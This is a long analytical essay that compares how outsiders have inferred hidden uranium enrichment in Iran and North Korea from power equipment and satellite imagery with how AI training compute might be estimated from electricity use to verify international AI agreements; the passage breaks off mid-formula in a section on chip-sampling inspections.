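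These accounts could all be partly true. The NCRI was the first to name the site in public, but that does not show who found it. Hibbs's version gives the most detail about how the site was found, though American officials had a reason to say that an exile group had not surprised them. Habib drew the opposite lesson from Natanz, arguing that satellite pictures can show a centrifuge plant in detail, but that somebody first has to supply its rough location.

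If Hibbs is right, analysts can find a centrifuge plant from imagery and purchase records without an informant, whereas in Negroponte's account the discovery depended on people who knew about the project and were willing to talk. Neither account involves anyone noticing a new load on the Iranian grid, and there would have been little to notice, since Iran had not yet put centrifuges in the big underground halls.

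### The tunnels near Qom

The IAEA regularly inspected Natanz after 2003, so Iran could not easily have used it to enrich uranium for weapons in secret. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official said that Iran's obvious option was therefore to build another hidden plant, and that American and allied intelligence services had spent several years looking for one.

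They settled on a tunnel complex in a mountain near the city of Qom. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* traces it to a tunnel facility of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel military force. Tunnels alone were weak evidence, because Iran had many. When asked why the three governments had not exposed the site sooner, the official said that early in construction "a facility like this could have multiple uses". The governments waited until the construction could hardly be for anything but centrifuges.

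On 21 September 2009 Iran sent the IAEA a short letter saying that it was building a second pilot enrichment plant, for uranium enriched to 5%. The three governments briefed the IAEA on 24 September, and their leaders announced the site in Pittsburgh the next day. The White House official said that Iran had learned the plant was no longer secret and had probably written the letter to protect itself. Iran denied hiding anything. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that Iran had to notify the agency only six months before putting gas into the centrifuges and had done so 18 months ahead. Crail explains in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* that Iran was relying on an older version of its reporting rules, which it had gone back to in 2007 without the IAEA's agreement.

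The officials said little about how they had identified the plant. They did not answer when reporters asked whether the deciding evidence was centrifuges, piping or something else, or which country had found the site first. Other documents from the same days give a few more details. In *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a US State Department cable to American embassies, diplomats wrote that new information earlier that year had raised their confidence that the site was for enrichment, and that Iran had been installing the infrastructure that centrifuges need. They added that only the most senior people in Iran's atomic energy organisation knew of the plant. In the US government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, officials cited "multiple sources of intelligence" on who was running the project.

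The Americans probably had an informant, intercepted messages or stolen documents as well as pictures of the mountain, because a photograph can't show who inside an organisation knows a secret. There is no mention of electricity in the cable or the Q&A. The "infrastructure" might have included a new substation or a set of generators, but that is a guess, and the officials were withholding their sources.

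Some outsiders doubted that the United States had known as much, or as early, as it claimed. IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) quotes an intelligence source who had seen the full 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran and said it discussed the danger of secret enrichment but mentioned no evidence of a second site. On this account, the United States was watching the mountain near Qom as one of many tunnel sites and did not see construction that looked like an enrichment plant until early 2009.

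Barzashka and Oelrich (2009) raised the same problem in *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*. They wrote that either the United States had not been sure what Iran was building or Iran had started building after the 2007 estimate. US officials replied that the new plant did not contradict the estimate, but the White House also claimed to have had information about the plant's purpose "from the very beginning". The two positions are easier to reconcile if "several years" describes how long the agencies had been watching the tunnels, and they reached a firm judgement about centrifuges only in 2009. Crail's account supports this reading, because in it the officials dated their high confidence to that year.

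Even after the announcement, the site was hard to find from above. Officials had said that it was near Qom, and Western diplomats had told reporters that it was on a mountain beside a particular highway. Independent analysts still took several days to produce images of possible sites, and the best analysis, from the defence publisher Jane's, placed it about 30 km north-east of the city. Iran then named the plant Fordo, usually spelled Fordow in English, after a village about 50 km south of Qom, apparently to honour the village's dead in the Iran-Iraq war. The name briefly led people to look on the wrong side of the city.

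### Fordow's probable load

Inspectors entered Fordow on 25 October 2009 and found no centrifuges installed. The United States had said that the plant would hold about 3,000 machines, and Iran gave the IAEA about the same number in its design information that autumn. Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, mentioned 7,000 in a radio interview.

The P-2 centrifuge is related to some of Iran's newer models. At Habib's figure of 200 watts each, 3,000 P-2s would draw about 0.6 MW, roughly as much as 500 American homes, and Mottaki's 7,000 would draw 1.4 MW. Pumps, cooling and ventilation for the tunnels would add to this, perhaps doubling it, and the ordinary needs of a military base would also add to it. Digging tunnels also takes electric fans, pumps and drills, so the load might not have risen much when construction ended and enrichment started.

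Even if someone had been metering the base, the electrical load would have revealed Fordow only once the plant was already making enriched uranium. Enrichment did not start until around the end of 2011, more than two years after the announcement.

The plant's electrical load would not have shown how dangerous it was either. The State Department admitted that it did not know which type of centrifuge Iran planned to install. If 3,000 centrifuges each did 1 SWU a year, the bottom of Habib's range for the older P-1, and were fed natural uranium, they would take nearly two years to make the IAEA's benchmark quantity for one bomb. If they had the P-2's output and were fed uranium already enriched to 3.5%, they could make seven or eight such quantities in one year. The official estimates fell between these extremes, with "a bomb or two a year" from the White House official and about one in the Q&A.

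The number of centrifuges at Fordow was suspicious because it did not fit Iran's stated purpose. A plant with 3,000 could not supply fuel for a power reactor, and Iran had designed Natanz for 54,000. The American case therefore rested on Fordow's size and secrecy, neither of which was inferred from its electricity use.

### Transformers, generators and cooling

Iran put its main centrifuge halls underground, but much of the equipment that serves them has to stay near the surface. Transformers need a connection to the grid, diesel generators need air and fuel deliveries, and cooling units must release heat outdoors. Analysts who already know about a site can look for this equipment in satellite images and watch it for changes.

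The size of the transformers gives an upper limit on the load, as it did at the Lanzhou diffusion plant in the 1960s. Backup generators are also a clue, because a centrifuge plant can't tolerate even a short loss of power. If the drive fails, rotors spinning faster than their first resonance slow down through it without control, and some may hit their casings. An analyst would therefore expect a centrifuge plant to have a small load and a lot of backup power, but so do hospitals and telephone exchanges.

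The table applies 200 watts per machine to several figures for Iran's plants. The IR-1, the version of the P-1 that Iran used in most of its cascades, may use less power.

| Plant | Centrifuges | Load at 200 W each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natanz as Iran designed it | 54,000 | about 11 MW |
| Natanz underground hall, June 2025 | over 18,400 | about 3.7 MW |
| Natanz, September 2009 | about 8,000 | about 1.6 MW |
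| Fordow, Mottaki's figure | 7,000 | about 1.4 MW |
| Fordow, American figure | about 3,000 | about 0.6 MW |

At its full planned size, Natanz would have needed a proper substation, but it would still have drawn only about a hundredth of the power Reeves estimated for Verkh-Neyvinsk.

An estimate of output from electrical load could also be far off at Natanz, a plant that inspectors visited regularly. In September 2009 the White House official said that about half of its 8,000 centrifuges were working and that they made about 2 kg of low-enriched uranium a day. If the product was 3.5% uranium-235 and the tails 0.4%, that rate was about 2,650 SWU a year, or 0.7 SWU per working machine. At 200 watts each, the 4,000 working machines would have used about 7 million kWh a year, or around 2,600 kWh per SWU, as much as gaseous diffusion uses.

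Even half the wattage would give 1,300 kWh per SWU. An analyst who assumed a modern figure of 50 kWh per SWU would have overestimated the output of Natanz by a factor of 25 to 50. Iran's first centrifuges seem to have been as inefficient for their type as the early Soviet and Chinese diffusion plants were for theirs. Inspectors didn't need to estimate output from electricity use because they could weigh the product.

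### The power failure of April 2021

Outsiders learn much more from damage to the power supply than from its normal operation. On 10 April 2021 Iran started up new advanced centrifuges at Natanz, and the next day the underground plant lost power. Iran called it sabotage and blamed Israel. The *New York Times*, citing intelligence officials, reported that an explosion had destroyed the protected internal power system that supplied the centrifuges. Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of how many centrifuges it had wrecked.

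The best public measure of the damage was the amount of enriched uranium Iran produced. According to the IAEA's quarterly reports, Iran's stock grew by about 525 kg between November 2020 and February 2021, and by about 273 kg in the following three months. The second figure is an estimate because Iran had restricted the inspectors' access in February, and part of the slowdown may have had other causes. But a fall of nearly half fits the loss of many machines.

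Someone who could see only the load on the grid would have learned less. Natanz was then running five or six thousand centrifuges, which at 200 watts each draw about 1 MW. Engineers operating a known substation would notice a sudden drop of 1 MW, but an outside observer couldn't tell from it whether the machines had broken or merely stopped. Within a week, Iran responded by starting to enrich uranium to 60% in the pilot plant at Natanz. This was a much more serious step than anything it had done there before, but the load was too small to stand out.

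### The attack of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Natanz at the start of a 12-day war. Rafael Grossi, the Director General of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the strikes had destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant and the site's electricity infrastructure, including a substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply and the backup generators. The IAEA had seen no sign of a direct hit on the underground hall at that point, but Grossi warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. A few days later he told the BBC that the loss of power had very probably severely damaged, if not destroyed, the roughly 15,000 centrifuges operating in the hall.

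The Institute for Science and International Security reached the same view in its *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* (2025). It estimated that more than 18,400 centrifuges were installed underground and about 700 more in the pilot plant. The IAEA then found signs in satellite images that the underground halls had also been hit directly, so nobody outside Iran can say how much of the damage came from the power failure alone.

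In this case, satellite images of power equipment supported a judgement about centrifuges that satellites could not see. That judgement depended on knowing where the substation was, that it served the centrifuge halls, how many machines the halls held (from years of inspection), and that both the main and backup supplies were gone. A search for an unknown plant would lack this information. If only the main supply had been destroyed, the backup generators might have kept the rotors turning.

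Fordow's weak point was its ventilation. The United States bombed the plant on 22 June, and *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, infers that the bombs hit shafts leading down to the underground rooms. It bases this on satellite pictures taken during construction, before Iran covered the work.

In October 2025, Rodgers reported in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* that there was virtually no activity at Natanz or Fordow and that Iran had not replaced the transformers and generators at Natanz. He took the images as clear evidence that enrichment there had stopped. American analysts drew a similar conclusion from missing transformers at Lanzhou in 1963, and they were wrong. Power equipment can be delivered by lorry, and a few mobile generators could supply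 the 3.7 MW that all the machines installed at Natanz together require.

Rodgers had better support for his conclusion than the analysts of 1963 had for theirs. Bombs had damaged both the halls and the power supply, the pictures showed no attempt to repair either, and, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials said they were no longer enriching. The missing transformers made these statements more likely to be true.

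### Iran in late 2026

The inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The attacks led to a complete suspension of inspection work, according to the IAEA (2025), and an agreement with Iran in September 2025 to resume it failed. Attackers hit nuclear sites again in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026. Reuters (2026) reported on satellite images that appeared to show two strikes on entrances to the underground plant at Natanz in the war's first days. The Jerusalem Post, citing a later analysis by the Institute, wrote that the strikes did little new damage to enrichment plants already destroyed in the earlier war.

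In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Murphy (2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before November 2026 were at the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr, and that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been working. Iran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In its November report the IAEA called access "critical" and urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards it, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

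Iran declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying, 17 months later, that it does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats have said they think it is in a tunnel network there. Outsiders know the city and the plant's purpose and have photographed the area repeatedly, but that has not been enough to locate it.

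Another tunnel complex, known as Pickaxe Mountain, lies 2 km south of Natanz. Iran announced in 2020 that it would build a centrifuge assembly hall there. Israeli intelligence reportedly told the United States that Iran moved centrifuges into the complex in the autumn of 2025. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) tested this claim with radar and optical images from 2020 to August 2026. The images showed more road traffic in 2026 than in any earlier year, new concrete around the entrances and excavated rock being removed. The analysts could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim, but the continuing construction made them doubt that the site was ready to enrich. They saw no change at Natanz itself.

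Power equipment would probably not settle the question either, because Iran already has uranium enriched to 60%. CSIS puts the stock at around 440 kg. Enriching all of it to 90%, with tails of 20%, would yield about 250 kg of weapons uranium, some nine times the IAEA's benchmark quantity, and would take only about 560 SWU. At the P-2's 350 kWh per SWU, a plant that did this over a year would draw about 23 kW. Doing it in a month would take about 270 kW and roughly 1,350 machines. The lighting and ventilation of a large tunnel complex probably draw more than 23 kW, and a generator inside the complex could easily supply 270 kW.

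### Yongbyon and Kangson

North Korea is the other country where outsiders have had to judge centrifuge plants mostly from overhead imagery. Its main nuclear site, Yongbyon, has been under close satellite surveillance for decades, yet the first centrifuge hall that foreigners saw there came as a surprise. North Korean officials showed it to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, in November 2010. They told him it held 2,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, which is enough to make about 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

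The plant was in a former reactor fuel factory at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors had left the site only in April 2009, so North Korea had fitted out the hall in about a year and a half. Many specialists concluded that the country must have practised somewhere else first. At 200 watts per machine, the hall would have drawn about 0.4 MW, on a site that already had reactors, laboratories and workshops.

Once analysts knew which building to watch, they used its cooling units as a sign of activity. Even a centrifuge plant has to keep its machines and power electronics at a steady temperature, so it usually has chillers or fans outside. The IAEA, which has had no access to North Korea since 2009, cited the operation of these units and regular vehicle movements in its annual reports as indications that the plant was in use.

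In 2021, analysts writing for 38 North, a website that studies North Korea, saw that the plant's cooling units had disappeared at about the time builders were extending the plant. The North Koreans could have shut the plant down, been replacing old equipment, or moved the cooling indoors. The extension made a lasting shutdown unlikely. For a time, though, the IAEA lost its best sign of operation at the plant, and the North Koreans could have removed that sign on purpose.

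Running chillers are also weak evidence of output. They show that someone is cooling a building, but not how many centrifuges are turning, how good they are, or whether the product is reactor fuel or weapons uranium.

The dispute over Kangson, an industrial site on the edge of Pyongyang, shows how hard it is to interpret a site whose purpose is unconfirmed. In 2018, press reports and independent analysts said that it was a secret enrichment plant and that US intelligence had been watching it for years. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, argued in 2020 that its features better fitted a factory making centrifuge parts. A large hall with a guarded perimeter, a modest power supply and some ventilation would suit either purpose. An enrichment plant with several times as many centrifuges as the Yongbyon hall would draw only a megawatt or two, no more than a machine shop of that size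 might use.

The strongest public evidence came from North Korean state media, which in September 2024 published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among rows of centrifuges at an unnamed site. Grossi told the IAEA's board that November that the pictures were consistent with the structure of Kangson's main building and a newly built annex. This strengthened the view that Kangson is an enrichment site, though the IAEA cannot confirm it without a visit. In June 2025 he reported that North Korea was constructing a building at Yongbyon with dimensions and features, including supporting infrastructure, similar to Kangson's.

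## Estimating AI compute from electricity as chips and algorithms improve

Training an AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on a huge set of examples. Thousands of specialised chips do the arithmetic, usually for weeks or months. Researchers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with fractional parts. Every operation uses some electricity, so the calculation that links an enrichment plant's load to its separative work has a close counterpart:

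average power (watts) = training compute (FLOP) / [FLOP achieved per joule × duration (seconds)]

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. FLOP per joule measures the efficiency of an AI site, as kilowatt-hours per SWU does for an enrichment plant, except that a higher FLOP per joule means a more efficient site.

An enrichment plant uses about the same amount of electricity per unit of enrichment until its operator replaces the machines. Each generation of AI chips, however, performs more operations per unit of electricity, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. An analyst would therefore have to update the conversion from electricity to AI capability every year.

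### A run of 10^26 FLOP

One example is a training run of 10^26 FLOP (1 followed by 26 zeros) on the chips at Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the site has as much computing power as about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the site's IT power, the capacity available for computing hardware alone, as about 946 MW.

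According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, one H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP a second when it works with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most of the largest training runs use. That gives the site's efficiency at full speed:

peak FLOP per joule = 1.1 million × 1.979 × 10^15 / 946 million watts ≈ 2.3 × 10^12

Chips in training fall well short of full speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assumed a utilisation of 40%, which means that the chips on average do 40% of the arithmetic they could do in theory. The site also needs power for cooling and for converting the incoming current. To allow for this, Epoch by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else. With 40% and 1.2:

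FLOP achieved per joule = 2.3 × 10^12 × 0.40 / 1.2 ≈ 7.7 × 10^11

Three months of 30 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

average power = 10^26 / (7.7 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 17 MW

The result is probably slightly high, since the calculation uses the chips' full rated power throughout. The run would occupy the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s and use about 36 million kWh. That is three times the electricity a diffusion plant would use to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and about 150 times what modern centrifuges would use.

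If the operator spreads the same run over twelve months, the number of chips falls to about 4,000 and the average load to about 4 MW, which is what about 3,500 American homes use. The whole of Colossus 2 could finish the run in about 32 hours. A company racing its competitors wants the model quickly, but an operator with something to hide could accept a slower run. Long runs are also becoming normal. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the ten largest training runs lasted 1.4 times longer each year between 2019 and 2025.

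### What an outsider would have to guess

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the 17 MW case. The utilisation figures of 30% and 60% are illustrations.

| Assumption changed | Average power |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17 MW |
| Chips as efficient as those at Google's Omaha site | 23 MW |
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger in Inner Mongolia | 41 MW |
| Utilisation of 30% or 60% | 22 or 11 MW |
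| 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 34 MW |
| Factor of 1.4 for cooling and power conversion | 20 MW |
| Run lasts twelve months | 4 MW |

The computing power a site gets from each megawatt depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt, and Colossus 2 works out at about 1,160. Epoch projects that the gap between Omaha and Horinger will widen by 2028, to about 2,290 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Omaha and about 400 at Horinger, so the same load would mean nearly six times as much computing at Omaha.

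These ratios are less reliable than they appear because Epoch mostly calculates a site's computing power from its electrical capacity and the chips its owner probably has. The ratios therefore partly repeat Epoch's assumptions about the chips. Colossus 2 is an exception, because its owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips. An analyst studying a secret site would have no such disclosure and would not know what chips the owner had bought.

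Utilisation is difficult to judge from electrical load because a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of training, taken from an earlier study of grid stability, in which the load drops by only about 30% of its peak while the chips exchange results. Poorly organised training therefore wastes power, much as the early machines at Lanzhou may have done.

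*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a more careful version of the calculation, in which an inspector measures the power used by the chips themselves and multiplies it by the operations they perform per watt. Operations per watt depend on factors including the chips' temperature, cooling and wear. Some of the power also goes into moving data or leaks away, so the link between power and operations is "not straightforward" even with instruments on the hardware.

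Compute can also be counted in different ways. An H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones, and a limit stated in FLOP may not specify the precision. Chips also repeat some operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An estimate from electricity could then be 50% higher than an honest declaration, unless the utilisation figure already excludes the repeated work.

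In a rough example, chip efficiency matters most of these unknowns. Suppose an analyst knows a site's power to within a factor of 1.4, the efficiency of its chips to within 1.6 and their utilisation to within 1.5, and that these errors are independent. Combined on a logarithmic scale, they make the FLOP estimate uncertain by a factor of about 2 either way. Measuring the power perfectly would reduce this only to 1.9, while identifying the chips, and so their efficiency, would reduce it to 1.7. Reeves had a similar problem at Verkh-Neyvinsk, where he knew the load to within 15% but not how efficient the plant was.

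### Training or something else

These estimates assume that the whole load is one training run. Data centres also run finished models to answer users' requests (inference), and many do ordinary computing. Epoch warns that a site can split its capacity among many jobs. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned AI supercomputers consistently had ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs, not counting the experiments that come before a final run. An analyst who attributed all of such a site's compute to one model would have overstated the training compute about tenfold.

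A centrifuge plant draws about the same power whether it makes reactor fuel or weapons uranium. Power measurements at an AI site may reveal more about its use, if they are fast enough. Large models are usually trained with all the chips computing together, pausing to exchange results and starting again about once a second, so the site's load rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing.

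Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre and a power meter that takes at least two readings a second. Their method tracks the rhythm of a training run's power use as it drifts, since a single overheating or slow chip can change the pace of the whole run. The method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

They then tried eight ways to disguise the training, of which only one worked well. The simulated operator drastically varied the amount of work in each cycle, which hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, though the method still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also meant the operator needed 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for a run of 10^26 FLOP, it would raise the load from 17 MW to between 32 and 62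 MW, or make the run last two to four times as long.

These results come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet tried the method on measurements from a real one. Other equipment with a similar cycle would also trigger a detection, and a developer whose chips do not all work in step might avoid one. The method also needs a meter at the site, because satellite images and annual generation figures, the kinds of evidence the CIA had for the Urals, cannot show a one-second cycle. An inspector could therefore use it to learn what a known data centre is doing, but not to find an unknown one.

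### How fast the signal fades

The change from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity needed per SWU by a factor of at least 25. How long AI would take to achieve the same reduction depends on what is being limited. Under a limit on FLOP, only better hardware reduces the electricity needed to reach the limit. If the limit is meant to prevent a particular capability, better algorithms also matter because they reduce the FLOP needed to reach that capability.

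Pilz and colleagues studied the AI supercomputers that ranked in the world's top ten when they first started up, from 2019 to early 2025. They found that performance per watt grew 1.34-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. At that rate, a 25-fold improvement takes about 11 years. Their separate trends for performance, which grew 2.5-fold a year, and power needs, which grew 2.0-fold, suggest a slower gain of 1.25-fold a year, or about 14 years for the same improvement. The direct measurement is the better one to use because the slower figure combines two separately fitted and rounded trends.

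Other estimates are similar. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) reports that rate for the best individual chips. Epoch's recent figures for the largest data centres show computing power growing about 3.3-fold a year and electrical capacity doubling every ten months, or growing about 2.3-fold a year, which implies that performance per watt rises about 1.43-fold a year. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch estimates most sites' computing power from their electrical capacity.

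Almost all of the improvement that Pilz and colleagues found came from new chips. Cooling and power conversion improved by less than 5% a year and were already close to ideal, so they can contribute little more. Efficiency jumps with each new generation of chips, so an analyst who missed a change of generation would make a sudden error, as would an analyst estimating enrichment at Novouralsk who missed the switch to centrifuges. But the jumps between chip generations are much smaller than that switch, and the chips are commercial products, so anyone can look up their performance.

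Performance per watt in these studies is theoretical peak speed divided by peak power, so it does not reflect changes in utilisation. It also leaves out part of the gain developers made over the same period by moving from 32-bit to 16-bit and then partly to 8-bit numbers. Halving the length again could roughly double FLOP per joule on chips designed for it. For anyone trying to stay under a power limit, that would equal more than two years of ordinary progress, although shorter numbers are less precise and may not suit every kind of training.

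Algorithms have a much larger effect. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast they cut the compute needed for a given result:

- Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year.
- Gundlach and colleagues put the improvement at around 3-fold a year.
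- Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it was about 4-fold.

The time to a 25-fold fall in power follows from the two yearly factors, h for hardware and a for algorithms:

years = ln(25) / ln(h × a)

| Yearly gain in performance per watt | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Years to a 25-fold fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25-fold | None | 14.4 |
| 1.34-fold | None | 11.0 |
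| 1.43-fold | None | 9.0 |
| 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.5 |
| 1.25-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 |
| 1.34-fold | 3-fold | 2.3 |
| 1.43-fold | 4-fold | 1.8 |

Once algorithms enter the calculation, the exact rate for chips hardly matters. The answer stays at around two years.

The agreement between the three algorithmic estimates is weaker support than it seems, because only Epoch's measures training compute directly. Amodei's was a guess. Gundlach and colleagues based theirs on falling prices for using openly published models, corrected for cheaper hardware, so it reflects the cost of running a model at least as much as the cost of training one. Epoch's estimate depends on the tests used to define performance. If those tests do not cover a skill essential to a dangerous use, the compute needed for that skill may fall faster or slower than threefold a year. A government working in secret might also lack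 the best methods, since leading companies keep many of theirs private. Its first attempts could use far more electricity than expected from the trend, as Iran's first centrifuges did.

Enrichment has no counterpart to improving algorithms. No discovery will reduce the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium, although an operator can avoid most of that work by starting from partly enriched material. An AI developer makes a similar saving by starting from an existing model, in addition to any gain from better algorithms.

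If the middle rates hold, with chips improving 1.34-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, the computation in the 17 MW run would need about 9 MW after two years and 7 MW after three. Using better algorithms too, a run that produced an equally capable model would need about 1 MW after two years and 260 kW after three, which is close to the 200 kW that Habib gave for a plant of 1,000 P-2 centrifuges. Algorithmic progress might slow down or stop well before then. Even with no better algorithms, chips that kept improving 1.34-fold a year would cut the 17 MW run's load to about 0.9 MW in ten years.

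*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment no longer sets it apart from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. The study concludes that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. With today's chips, a 10 MW site could already complete about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than twice the compute of the run in the example.

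An operator could also divide the work among several sites. Epoch notes that developers have trained models this way over connected sites, though only at a scale well below the largest runs. Split evenly among a dozen sites, the three-month run would draw about 1.4 MW at each.

### The growth of the largest sites

The biggest AI data centres have become more conspicuous every year because companies have added chips faster than the chips have improved. Among leading supercomputers, Summit at Oak Ridge had the highest power requirement in January 2019, at 13 MW. By March 2025 the highest was Colossus, at about 300 MW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power requirement for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

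| Data centre | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Not among the five largest |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Not among the three largest | 2,263 MW (2028) |

New Carlisle already has about as much capacity as Reeves estimated for the load at Verkh-Neyvinsk, and Fairwater Wisconsin should pass the 2,000 MW that Lowenhaupt gave for the American enrichment complex at Oak Ridge. The data center figures cover only computing hardware, and cooling would add about a fifth at New Carlisle.

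Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends of 2019 to 2025 continued, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 GW, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a lower forecast of more than 4 GW for a leading training run by 2030, made by Epoch and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI. Even if developers spread runs across the country to find enough power, the sites would be easy to see. Epoch has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, which would average more than 800 MW each.

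Epoch estimates capacity from the same features that analysts watched at Natanz and Yongbyon, but with much better information. It learns of sites from company announcements, news reports and earlier research, then looks in satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Images taken over months show when buildings get roofs and when equipment arrives. Local governments in the United States often publish the permits for diesel generators, which list how many there are and their sizes.

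Its main calculation for a site whose chips it does not know starts with the cooling, since nearly all the electricity turns into heat:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch estimated the capacity of each unit by comparing its type, size and number of fans with the specifications of hundreds of products. At one building of Google's Omaha site, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow given in a permit converts to almost the same figure.

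When Epoch knows the number of chips, it multiplies that number by the power each server uses per chip and adds 14% for other computing equipment. It considers this method more reliable but can rarely use it. For Abilene, it had six sources, with estimates from 139 to 190 MW per building including cooling, and it settled on 147 MW.

Epoch says that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Fairwater Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Like the transformer capacity at Lanzhou, the estimates also show how much power a site could draw, and a data centre may use much less.

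Outsiders would find it harder to estimate AI compute in a country without public permits or company statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so another group might struggle to repeat the work.

Epoch's database, which concentrates on the largest sites, covered about 46% (range 30 to 79%) of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026. Epoch expects that it is missing many sites under 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten looked instead at who owns the chips. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners, while the example run needs only about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

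A prohibited run might also take place inside a known site. The 10^26 FLOP run would use about 14 MW of IT power for three months, just over 1% of New Carlisle's capacity. If the estimate for that site is off by a factor of 1.4, the error is at least 300 MW. The load of the Soviet pilot centrifuge plant of 1957 was hidden in the same way.

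## What the uranium record suggests for checking AI agreements

Most researchers who design checks for AI agreements would count chips and use electricity only as a supporting clue. The agreements they have in mind would ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP or require a licence for them. The CIA had to work from electrical loads because it could not enter the Soviet plants. An AI agreement could give inspectors access, which would let them collect better evidence, as the IAEA did when it weighed the uranium at Natanz.

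### What the proposals use electricity for

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early way to check AI agreements without using power data. At random moments, software built into each AI chip would store a hash (a short code that practically no other data would produce) of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the codes and ask for the training record behind each one. They would then rerun short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust. Shavit acknowledged that researchers had already found ways to fool early versions of this last step.

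Inspectors need to find only one chip from a banned run, so they can check a sample. For a probability p of catching the run, they need:

chips to check = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

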